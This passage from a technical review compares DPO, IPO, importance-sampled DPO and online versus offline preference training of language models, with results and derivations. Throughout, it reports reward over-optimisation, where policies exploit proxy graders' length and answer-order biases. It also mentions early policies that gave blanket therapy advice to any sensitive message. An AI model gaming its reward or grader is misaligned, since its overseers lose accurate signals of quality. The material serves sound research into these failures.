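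| Method | Loss | Effect once m is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | Keeps raising m, with less and less force |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops raising m |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Lowers m back towards 1 |

Under IPO, the target odds grow by a factor of exp(1/λ), or about 2.7 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.5, no matter how certain the preference looks. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not.

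But the IPO loss also depends only on m, so it can't distinguish between the two policies in the three-output example. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), training with either DPO or IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons caused large declines on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on two sets of maths problems. The preference data had little to do with these skills, and the paper attributes the declines to a failure of KL regularisation. IPO therefore seems to fix the problem of near-certain preferences without ensuring that the policy stays close to the reference policy elsewhere.

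### Why preferred outputs can become less likely

DPO training often makes both the preferred and the rejected outputs less probable. The loss allows this as long as the rejected output's probability falls faster. Under policy 1, A falls from 0.45 to 0.001 while the margin grows.

Some of this decline is expected in the standard procedure. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred outputs before DPO begins, so those outputs look roughly like samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, in this case,

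average of ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) ≈ −KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. Any change in the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the preferred outputs.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives each of ten acceptable answers 10% of the time, and training raises the best one to 91% and lowers the others to 1% each. Quality improves, but the average log-ratio over the ten answers is about −1.85. In the experiments, the policy's quality rose at first as the preferred outputs became less likely, and fell only after their probability had dropped further. A fall in the preferred outputs' probability means that probability is moving to outputs the graders may never have judged, but it doesn't prove damage.

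### Three methods at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of λ, which allowed different amounts of KL divergence. They measured each trained model's win rate by having GPT-4 compare its summaries with those in the dataset on 256 posts that the model hadn't seen. With that many posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between individual runs mean little.

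For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with larger KL budgets performed best after training on about 25% of the dataset and then got worse as the divergence continued to grow. At a batch size of 128, that is roughly 180 of about 720 updates. Each run went through the data only once, so repeated training on the same comparisons can't explain the decline.

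Model size strongly affected over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences at the same λ, had low win rates and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO showed little or none. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger reward model helped but a larger policy gave little protection. This is compatible with the DPO result, because a larger DPO model is also a larger implicit reward model.

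IPO kept the divergence lower than the other methods and over-optimised less, as expected from Azar and colleagues' argument. SLiC's loss stops rewarding a larger margin at m = 1, but SLiC still performed much like DPO, so a finite target may not be enough to limit over-optimisation. IPO also penalises margins above its target, which could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

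Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of KL divergence, fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Their other formula, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about as well, so it is unclear which of the two suits offline training better. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar declines when they used DPO and SLiC to train a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on a dialogue dataset.

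The usual training statistics did little to help a developer decide when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was equally uninformative.

Length was part of the problem. Across held-out prompts, the implicit reward correlated more strongly with answer length in smaller models and in runs with small KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. Correcting the loss for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

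They also relate DPO to extrapolation error. A language model's score for each possible next token can be read as a Q-value. The value of an unfinished answer then depends on all the tokens that could follow it, including ones the dataset never shows in that position:

value = λ ln(sum over next tokens of exp(Q/λ)).

When λ is small, this is close to the highest Q-value, as in the Q-learning target. If this reading is right, DPO relies on guesses about unseen tokens without sampling them, and a weaker KL penalty makes those guesses more optimistic. That would fit the earlier decline in runs with larger KL budgets, but Rafailov and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and didn't measure the errors directly.

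### A correction for measuring change on the wrong outputs

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* traces the problem to where offline training measures the policy's movement. When m is small, the DPO loss is approximately

ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

The middle term pushes the margin up, and the squared term limits it. If the current policy generates the pairs, the squared term changes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. In offline training the pairs come from the reference policy, so the squared term constrains the policy only on the reference policy's outputs. Once the policy has moved away from the reference policy, part of the squared term also lowers the probability of both outputs in each pair, and this effect strengthens as the distance grows.

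In the three-output example, a policy that drifted towards C in online training would start to generate C, and the squared term would push C's probability back down. With a fixed dataset containing only A and B, C never appears in training, so the squared term can't make this correction. In a test with four possible actions, the squared term's gradient closely matched the KL gradient when λ was large. When λ was small, the match was poor, and the two gradients could point in opposite directions.

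The proposed correction multiplies each comparison's loss by an importance weight:

weight = [π(w)/π₀(w)] × [π(l)/π₀(l)].

The method weights each comparison by the product of two ratios, one for each output. Each ratio is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If both outputs are half as likely under the current policy, the comparison counts a quarter as much. On average, this makes comparisons from the reference policy stand in for comparisons from the current one. A few huge weights could dominate training, so the method caps them.

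The main test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold model agreed with 75.2% of held-out preference labels. Training made two passes through a dataset of synthetic summary comparisons. At the weakest penalty, λ = 0.01, all the competing methods except χPO, which uses a chi-squared penalty, peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The corrected version, IS-DPO, kept improving or stayed level, and its divergence stopped growing at roughly 30 nats (a square root of about 5.5).

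The gains were smaller in separate tests of dialogue and instruction following. The first two columns of results are win rates against the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset.

| Method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
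| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

On the dialogue task, IS-DPO beat DPO by about three points under both judges, the reward model and GPT-4, which is more than the variation between its three runs. Its lead on MT-Bench was tiny, and χPO did better on AlpacaEval. The reward model rated the length-corrected version above DPO, but GPT-4 rated it far below DPO, so an improvement of a few points under one judge alone would be weak evidence.

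Much of the benefit seems to come from automatic early stopping. As training continued, the average ratio of the current to the reference probability fell, so the comparisons had less and less effect. Early stopping doesn't explain all of the benefit, though, because with a stronger penalty (λ = 0.1), IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the competing methods did and reached a higher win rate.

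Weighting the comparisons can't add judgements that the dataset lacks. Under policy 1 in the three-output example, the comparison between A and B would have a weight of about five billionths, so training would almost stop with the policy still producing C. The proof that the correction matches online training assumes that the reference policy and the current policy can produce the same outputs. Even if they can, a finite dataset may contain no examples of an output that the current policy has come to produce often.

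## Experiments that compare online and offline training

A policy trained online can exploit the errors of a frozen reward model, and a policy trained offline can drift towards outputs that its dataset doesn't contain. It is hard to tell which problem does more harm, because the usual online and offline methods also differ in loss function, tuning and compute. In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same loss function for both and measured quality against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had done.

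### One loss function, two sources of outputs

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss, which accepts pairs of outputs from any source. PPO wouldn't have worked because it needs fresh samples. They used four public datasets of human comparisons: one from OpenAI on summaries, two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness, and one from Chat Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots.

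For each task, a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters was trained to compare two answers to a prompt and estimate the chance that the first is better. Its labels replaced the human ones on every pair in the dataset. The offline policy trained directly on these relabelled pairs. A proxy preference model with 770 million parameters was trained on the same pairs and chose the better answers in the online runs. Both policies had 770 million parameters and started from the same fine-tuned model.

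The final measure was how often a policy's answers beat a fixed opponent's on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was strong because it had trained online against the gold model.

Both methods over-optimised, as their win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. But at a given divergence the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

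The tuning and the starting model both favoured offline training. Every online run used the same settings, with 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, while the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates and regularisation strengths and up to 20,000 steps. The starting model had been trained to imitate both answers in every pair, so the offline data looked much like its own outputs. However, the online runs used more computing because they needed a proxy and constant sampling, and Tang and colleagues did not try to equalise the amount.

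The online runs also had the weakness that Dearnaley's argument predicts. Tang and colleagues checked the proxy against the gold model on pairs from successive stages of an online run, and found that the proxy became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. The proxy also slightly favoured whichever answer came first, even though the order had been randomised in its training. The online policies easily exploited this bias, so the researchers had to score each pair in both orders and compare the results. When the online policies outperformed the offline ones, the researchers had therefore already found and corrected the proxy's most obvious flaw.

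### Replaying an online run in a different order

The gap may be due to the greater variety of online data. An online run of 4,000 steps produces 128,000 pairs from a policy that keeps changing, and a fixed dataset with the same range of answers might work just as well.

Tang and colleagues tested this by saving everything an online run generated, including the labels, and using it as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order repeats the online run, because the starting weights and batches are identical. They confirmed that the two runs matched, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. They then shuffled the pairs, which changed only the order of the data.

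The shuffled data hardly improved on the ordinary offline data, with the partial exception of Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. On the other datasets, training on the same examples as the online run wasn't enough to match it. The policy apparently needed to train on them at about the time it was producing similar answers itself.

The timing doesn't have to be exact. With a little shuffling, performance stayed level, and only with more did it drop sharply.

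The design comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021). The paper extends an earlier experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which two programs learned from one program's experience. It also draws on a 1963 psychology experiment that coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only that animal developed normal vision. In the machine version, two Q-learning networks with different starting weights learned Atari games from the same data in the same order, but only the active network chose the moves.

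The passive network generally failed to learn to play well. On average across 57 games, the two networks disagreed about the best move in more than 75% of situations. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the usual explanation, which is that a Q-learning program trains on its own estimates, so one overestimate leads to another. When they gave the passive network the active network's estimates as targets, the gap between the networks shrank only slightly. They concluded that this feedback makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

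In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy started out playing exactly like the original, yet it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. They attribute the decline to the network's guesses about moves that rarely appear in the data. The gap shrank substantially when the passive network generated 10% to 20% of its own training data, and disappeared when it generated half.

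The Atari result was less surprising than the language-model result because an Atari game, like a game of Go, returns the true score. The online policies in the 2024 experiment got their labels from a proxy trained only on the offline dataset.

The replay result also depends on the loss function. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler loss that imitates the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, but this time training on the shuffled data did about as well as the online run. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly when training also makes losing answers less likely.

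A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of an answer shifts probability to other answers. This corrects a real fault if the policy often gives the answer, but if the policy doesn't give it, the loss can keep lowering its probability without improving the policy's output, and nothing checks the side effects on other answers. This explanation fits the earlier finding that the squared term in the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty only on pairs from the current policy, but nobody has measured the effect directly in the replay experiment.

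### Better data and bigger policies

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training does worse because the answers in its fixed dataset are too weak. They took policies that had reached very high win rates through online training and used them to generate both answers to each prompt. They labelled the pairs with the gold model and trained a new offline policy on them for 20,000 steps. The new policy improved slightly on its starting point, but its win rate stayed low, far below those of the policies that had generated its data.

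The form of the IPO loss suggests why. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two excellent answers 0.1% of the time, and the loss at the chosen λ is lowest when the better one is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. Probabilities of 0.176% and 0.024% meet that condition, but the policy still gives either answer only 0.2% of the time. If the starting policy gives each answer 10% of the time, the same change in the ratio can move the probabilities to 17.6% and 2.4%, which users would notice.

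Other datasets in the experiment fit this account. Here "early" and "late" refer to policies after 800 and 4,000 steps of online training.

| Who wrote the two answers | Offline result |
|---|---|
| Starting policy and early policy | Good, and similar overall to the original dataset |
| Early policy and late policy | Poor |
| Late policy, both answers | Poor |
| Original dataset, which resembles the starting policy | Good, and hard to beat |

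It helped to have at least one of the two answers come from the starting policy, which makes the beginning of an offline run resemble the beginning of an online one. A larger difference in quality between the two answers didn't help by itself.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the proxy ranks answers more accurately than the offline policy, and found that it does. The proxies reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at around 70% when their implicit rewards were used to rank the pairs. But among offline runs, more accurate ranking was not associated with better answers. The online policies ranked the original pairs slightly worse than chance and still generated the best answers. Part of the reason may be that these policies had shifted to generating answers unlike either one in the pair.

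Larger policies narrowed the gap but did not close it. With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy, the best result from shuffled replay came much closer to the best online result on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly as policies grew. This may mean that order matters less for large models than for small ones. Even the 11-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their models were well short of the state of the art.

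### A later test with an 8-billion-parameter model

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports a 2025 test by Meta on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers varied how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights. It received them after every update in the fully online runs, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in the semi-online runs, and never in the offline runs. The offline pairs therefore came from the starting model, the kind of data that worked best in the 2024 experiment.

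The researchers trained separate models for maths and for following general instructions. A program checked each maths answer against the known one, while a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses to instructions. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and scores on two instruction-following tests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
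|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Every online and semi-online run beat the offline one. On maths, the reward is close to the true goal, so a reward model's mistakes can't explain why the offline policy did worse. Semi-online training did about as well as fully online training on maths, even with 100 updates between refreshes, which agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. On instructions, training with 100 updates between refreshes was too unstable.

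The comparison doesn't hold KL divergence equal, so the online models may have scored higher partly by moving further from the reference model. The online policies also exploited the reward model, which scored long answers too highly, and answers got longer throughout the online and semi-online runs. The researchers therefore chose the saved version of each model with the highest reward after a correction for length. Without that correction, they might have picked a later and worse version. AlpacaEval's win rate is also corrected for length.

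Online training on instruction following alone also made the model worse at maths. Its accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500 and from 23.7% to 15.0% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek similarly saw programming performance fall as its helpfulness reward rose. Training on both tasks together avoided most of the decline, with scores of 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. There are no matching figures for an offline policy trained on instruction following alone, so the decline may not be due to the answers being generated online.

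### Coverage of the outputs a policy might produce

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains the gap in terms of coverage, which it defines using the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). This ratio is how many times as likely an output y is under a new policy as under the reference policy that supplied the data. Global coverage means the ratio stays below some constant C for every policy and output. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

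They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives outputs 1 and 2 and never gives output 3. A policy can have implicit rewards for outputs 1 and 2 that are almost exactly right, but each slightly too low. Its probabilities for those two outputs then add up to less than one, and the remainder has to go to output 3. Since the reference policy never gives that output, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity, even though the policy fits the dataset almost perfectly.

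Online training with a KL penalty avoids this outcome as long as the reward model's scores have a limit. If no score is larger than R in absolute value, the finished policy satisfies

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R/λ.

The policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. So its penalty, λ × KL, can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most 2R. Its KL from the reference policy is therefore at most 2R/λ, and local coverage is enough. If ε is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's outputs, the policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε, with C now taken only over policies within that distance.

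Song and colleagues say this helps explain why online methods are less prone to reward hacking when the data cover too little, which is nearly the opposite of Dearnaley's conclusion. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the size of C. Suppose the reward model overrates the useless output that occurs once in 10,000 by 2 points and makes no other errors. Then ε is 0.0004 and √ε is 0.02. A policy that always gives this output makes it 10,000 times as common, at a divergence of 9.2 nats. With scores between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit on divergence is 20 nats, which allows this policy, so C is at least 10,000. The bound on the shortfall is then at least about 200 points, times the constant, on a scale only 2 points wide, so the guarantee is valid but gives no protection.

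Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence permits very large ratios, up to exp(KL/π(y)) for an output y. With a divergence of about one nat, an output that now appears 10% of the time could be roughly 22,000 times as common as before.

Their experiment tests a narrower claim, that online samples help because they show how far the policy has really moved. Their method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. Nobody labels those samples, so they bring in no new judgements of quality. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

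| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and moved much less. The improvement for the smaller model is less certain, since win rates varied by about 2.5 percentage points between the three runs. Part of DPO's movement evidently did not improve quality, which helps explain why offline training looks inefficient on a graph of quality against KL. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates remained below those reported for PPO, so measuring the movement properly closes only part of the gap.

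Shuffled replay contains nearly everything the online policy wrote, but with the IPO loss it still fell short of online training on most datasets. Good coverage may be necessary for offline training to work well, but the 2024 results imply that the timing of the examples matters too.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training produce the same policy under idealised conditions, so in theory there should be no gap between them.

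The proof builds on the algebra behind DPO. Offline training finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons. Online training first fits a reward model to the same comparisons, then finds the best policy for that model under a KL penalty. This policy's implicit reward is in effect the reward model's score. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards, both methods reach the same best fit and the same final policy. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the policy network can represent it.

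Another argument is that the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons, and the policy's own samples add none because the reward model labels them. With enough computing power, a developer could work out the best policy for a given reward model without sampling.

Swamy and colleagues still found the gap when they tested the theory on summaries. They trained the online and offline versions with DPO, using the same settings, starting model and human comparisons. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, had the reward model rank them, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, which had not supplied the training labels, judged the results and preferred the online version. A further round of online training also improved a finished offline policy, with no new human data. These results weaken the suspicion that the 2024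 result depended on using a preference model as the judge.

The online version differs slightly from a continuous run because each round draws its samples from the policy as it was at the start of that round. The best and worst of 25 summaries also probably differ more than the two summaries in an ordinary pair.

Swamy and colleagues then look for the assumption that fails. They don't think regularisation fully explains the gap, because adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close it and their two versions used the same regulariser. Extra samples also don't seem to make the search for a good policy easier in general, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round barely changed the win rate.

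Their own explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one. For a maze, a reward model only needs to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy must choose the right direction at every square. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy fitted to the same comparisons. The online stage then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies.

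The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent. When all three started from the same network and data, an ordinary reward model ranked unseen pairs best, a policy's log-probabilities came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of n samples, once n was large. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked samples nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which the explanation predicts if good summaries are easy to recognise.

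A reward function that is easy to learn can still be easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that, on the same task, larger reward models withstood more optimisation before true quality fell. A network that learns simple functions first may also learn a wrong one first, such as "longer is better". The explanation accounts well for the improvement early in an online run, but for little of what happens late in one.

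### Solutions close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that online training has an advantage because it tends to find solutions near the starting policy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, in several different ways. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 5, or 1.6 nats. A model that learns to give only one textbook solution, which it used to give 1% of the time, is also always correct, but its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

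Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard online method with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the perfect policy nearest to the starting policy, even without a KL penalty. The method samples answers from the current policy and shifts probability towards the ones that pass. Training a policy to imitate answers from another source does not tend to lead to the nearest perfect policy.

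One experiment compared four methods of training a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions. Two were online and two used fixed data, and one of each kind learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. Both online methods reached the same accuracy as the fixed-data methods with much less KL divergence from the starting model, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. The models that diverged less also kept more of their other abilities. KL divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task.

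A fixed dataset can match online training if it contains the right answers. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would require the least change to the model, and imitating those labels beat online training. Imitating the outputs of a model trained online did about as well as the online training itself. In the 2024 experiment, data from a strong online policy hardly helped under the IPO loss, which only has to change the ratio of good answers to bad ones, whereas imitation makes the good answers more common. This difference in loss reconciles the two results, since imitating the winners in shuffled replay also matched online training.

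All of these rewards were for correct answers, so the experiments measured forgetting, not over-optimisation of a learned score. The theorem applies to whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge also accepts a useless output that occurs once in 10,000. If the model starts out correct 20% of the time, the nearest policy that always passes gives the useless output only 0.05% of the time. If correct answers are as rare as the useless output, it gives the useless output half the time. Lyu and colleagues' results followed this pattern, with exploitation on hard problems but not on easy ones. A preference for nearby solutions therefore protects against flaws that are rarer than success. It does not protect against a graded reward that scores the useless output above the correct ones, because the policy can keep increasing its reward by producing more of it.

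### Greater exposure with better average results

Some evidence from the online runs supports the argument that online training is more exposed to a grader's errors. The proxy became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policies exploited its bias toward the first answer and, in the Meta test, toward long answers. But within the range tested, the correction a policy gets from having its own answers scored helped more than the proxy's errors hurt.

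That range was modest, because the online runs by Tang and colleagues produced about 256,000 answers each, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. A flaw that begins in one of every 10,000 answers would appear about 26 times in a run of 256,000 if training didn't spread it. That is far less often than the flaws that took hold in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A flaw that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear at all.

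Win rates also detect rare harm poorly. If 1% of a policy's answers became disastrous, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point, and with 2,048 prompts, chance moves a win rate near 50% by about that much. A curve's peak is even less informative about a run that continues past it. Developers who can measure only the proxy don't know where the peak is. On this evidence, those who can measure true quality, and will therefore stop near the peak, should probably prefer online training.

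Policies at equal KL aren't necessarily equally exposed to the proxy's errors. Much of an offline policy's divergence may come from changes that improve neither real quality nor any grader's score, as the HyPO results suggest, while more of an online policy's divergence comes from changes that raise the proxy reward. At first those changes mostly improve real quality, but later the online policy exploits the proxy's mistakes just as efficiently. A comparison at equal KL favors the more efficient method and can't separate these two stages unless it continues well past the peak in real quality.

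The judges in these studies (the gold models, the answer-checking program and GPT-4o) also stayed the same whatever the policies wrote, so the results don't cover graders whom a policy can influence.

A fixed dataset limits which mistaken judgements a policy can learn from, but the three-output proof shows that it doesn't limit which outputs can gain probability. Dearnaley's ranking is therefore too strong if it means that offline training is safer in every respect. Failures from offline training may still be easier to notice. When offline training shifts probability to strange outputs, it doesn't select them for their appeal, so many are probably bad in obvious ways. Online training reinforces bad outputs that the grader scores highly, so a developer who checks the finished model with a similar grader is likely to miss them.

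## Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback

Tang and colleagues trained the proxy reward model for their online runs only on the original dataset, and it became less accurate as the policy moved away from that data. A developer can instead collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. More online training then reduces over-optimisation, because the policy's new outputs are the examples the reward model needs to stay accurate.

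The flaw described earlier appears in one of every 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs, so a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it. Once training has raised the rate to 1%, a sample of 1,000 from the current policy will contain about ten cases. Judges who recognise the flaw will mark those outputs down, and the retrained reward model can learn to do the same.

### Feedback during training, from 2017 to 2022

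In an early test of this idea, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or any other true reward. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, a reward model learned from their choices, and each program learned to increase the predicted reward. All three processes ran at the same time, so the reward model kept receiving comparisons of the program's latest behaviour.

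In one variation, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of the run. The labels came from the true reward, so they contained no human error, but the programs still did poorly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the program's behaviour changed during training, so a reward model fitted to early play captured only part of the true reward. When the reward model received fresh comparisons throughout the run, the program did nearly as well as one trained on the real Pong score.

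This probably overstates the danger for chatbots. The game-playing programs started by playing randomly, so the early clips showed little competent play, and no penalty kept later play close to early play. A chatbot's reference policy already writes passable answers, and a KL penalty can keep later answers fairly similar to them.

In 2022, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies weekly because Bai and colleagues had noticed that the reward models were less reliable at high scores. They suspected that the data contained too few very good answers, so they asked paid workers to compare new answers from their best policies. They mixed these comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on the result. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

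An experiment tested the benefit of fresh feedback by comparing two training runs of a 52-billion-parameter model. One run used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, split equally between the original dataset, answers chosen by best-of-n, and answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Both runs used the same settings and amount of data, so the improvement came from which answers people had judged.

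The newer comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of test comparisons from the original dataset, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from the reinforcement-learning policies. As answers improve, the differences between them become subtler, so later rounds may need more comparisons to correct the reward model by the same amount.

Workers giving fresh feedback also have to be asked the right question. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies responded to any sensitive message with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Workers testing for harmful behaviour had chosen the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply would look like. More data of the same kind would not have shown this, and Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best answer instead.

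### What k rounds could gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much retraining could help. In a single round, the gold score is d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that a run covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and adds

(d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)).

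Since ln(d/k) equals ln d − ln k, the k rounds together give

gold score = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

This is b × d × ln k more than a single round gives over the same distance, because each round restarts on the steep early part of the curve.

The slope of the new curve is a − b ln d + b ln k − b. Setting it to zero gives the distance at the peak,

d = k × exp(a/b − 1).

The gold score at the peak is b times this distance, or k × b × exp(a/b − 1). Both the peak distance and the peak score are therefore k times their single-round values. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.3, four rounds move the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 41 and raise the peak score from 3.1 to 12.4. A developer who stopped at the old distance of 10.3 would still get a gold score of 7.4 instead of 3.1.

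This estimate is optimistic because it keeps a and b constant, which assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the policy it scores as the first one was around the reference policy. Both coefficients depend on the amount of data, so a developer would probably need at least as many new comparisons in each round as in the first. Splitting a fixed number of comparisons into k parts would make each reward model worse.

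The estimate also adds the distances covered in separate rounds. Gao and colleagues based this on how KL grows within a single run, where d increases roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The distances would not add up this way if a later round moved the policy in a different direction or partly reversed an earlier change.

The formula puts no limit on k. With the same values of a and b, a thousand tiny rounds over a distance of 10.3 would give a gold score of about 24, and adding more rounds would raise it indefinitely. This is because the fitted curve has an infinite slope at zero, which is unrealistic. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some unknown maximum number of rounds. They also note that retraining leaves the a term unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss from random noise in the reward model.

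### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all the results combine eight runs.

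In the first round, the gold score fell sharply to below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The size of the improvement depended on how the rounds were connected.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All rounds pooled, a sample from every round, or the latest round only | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
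| Reward used to train the policy | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, the average and the lowest score came close to pooling |
| Starting point for the policy | The reference policy, the previous round's final policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | The reference policy was the most reliable |

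Pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so some of its advantage may come from quantity. But quantity can't explain why training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, which used the same number. The later comparisons came from a policy that had already been optimised, so they covered the kinds of answers that the next policy was likely to produce.

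The first round may have been unusually weak. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The threshold may differ for other models and data, but a developer who starts with a large dataset could benefit less from retraining.

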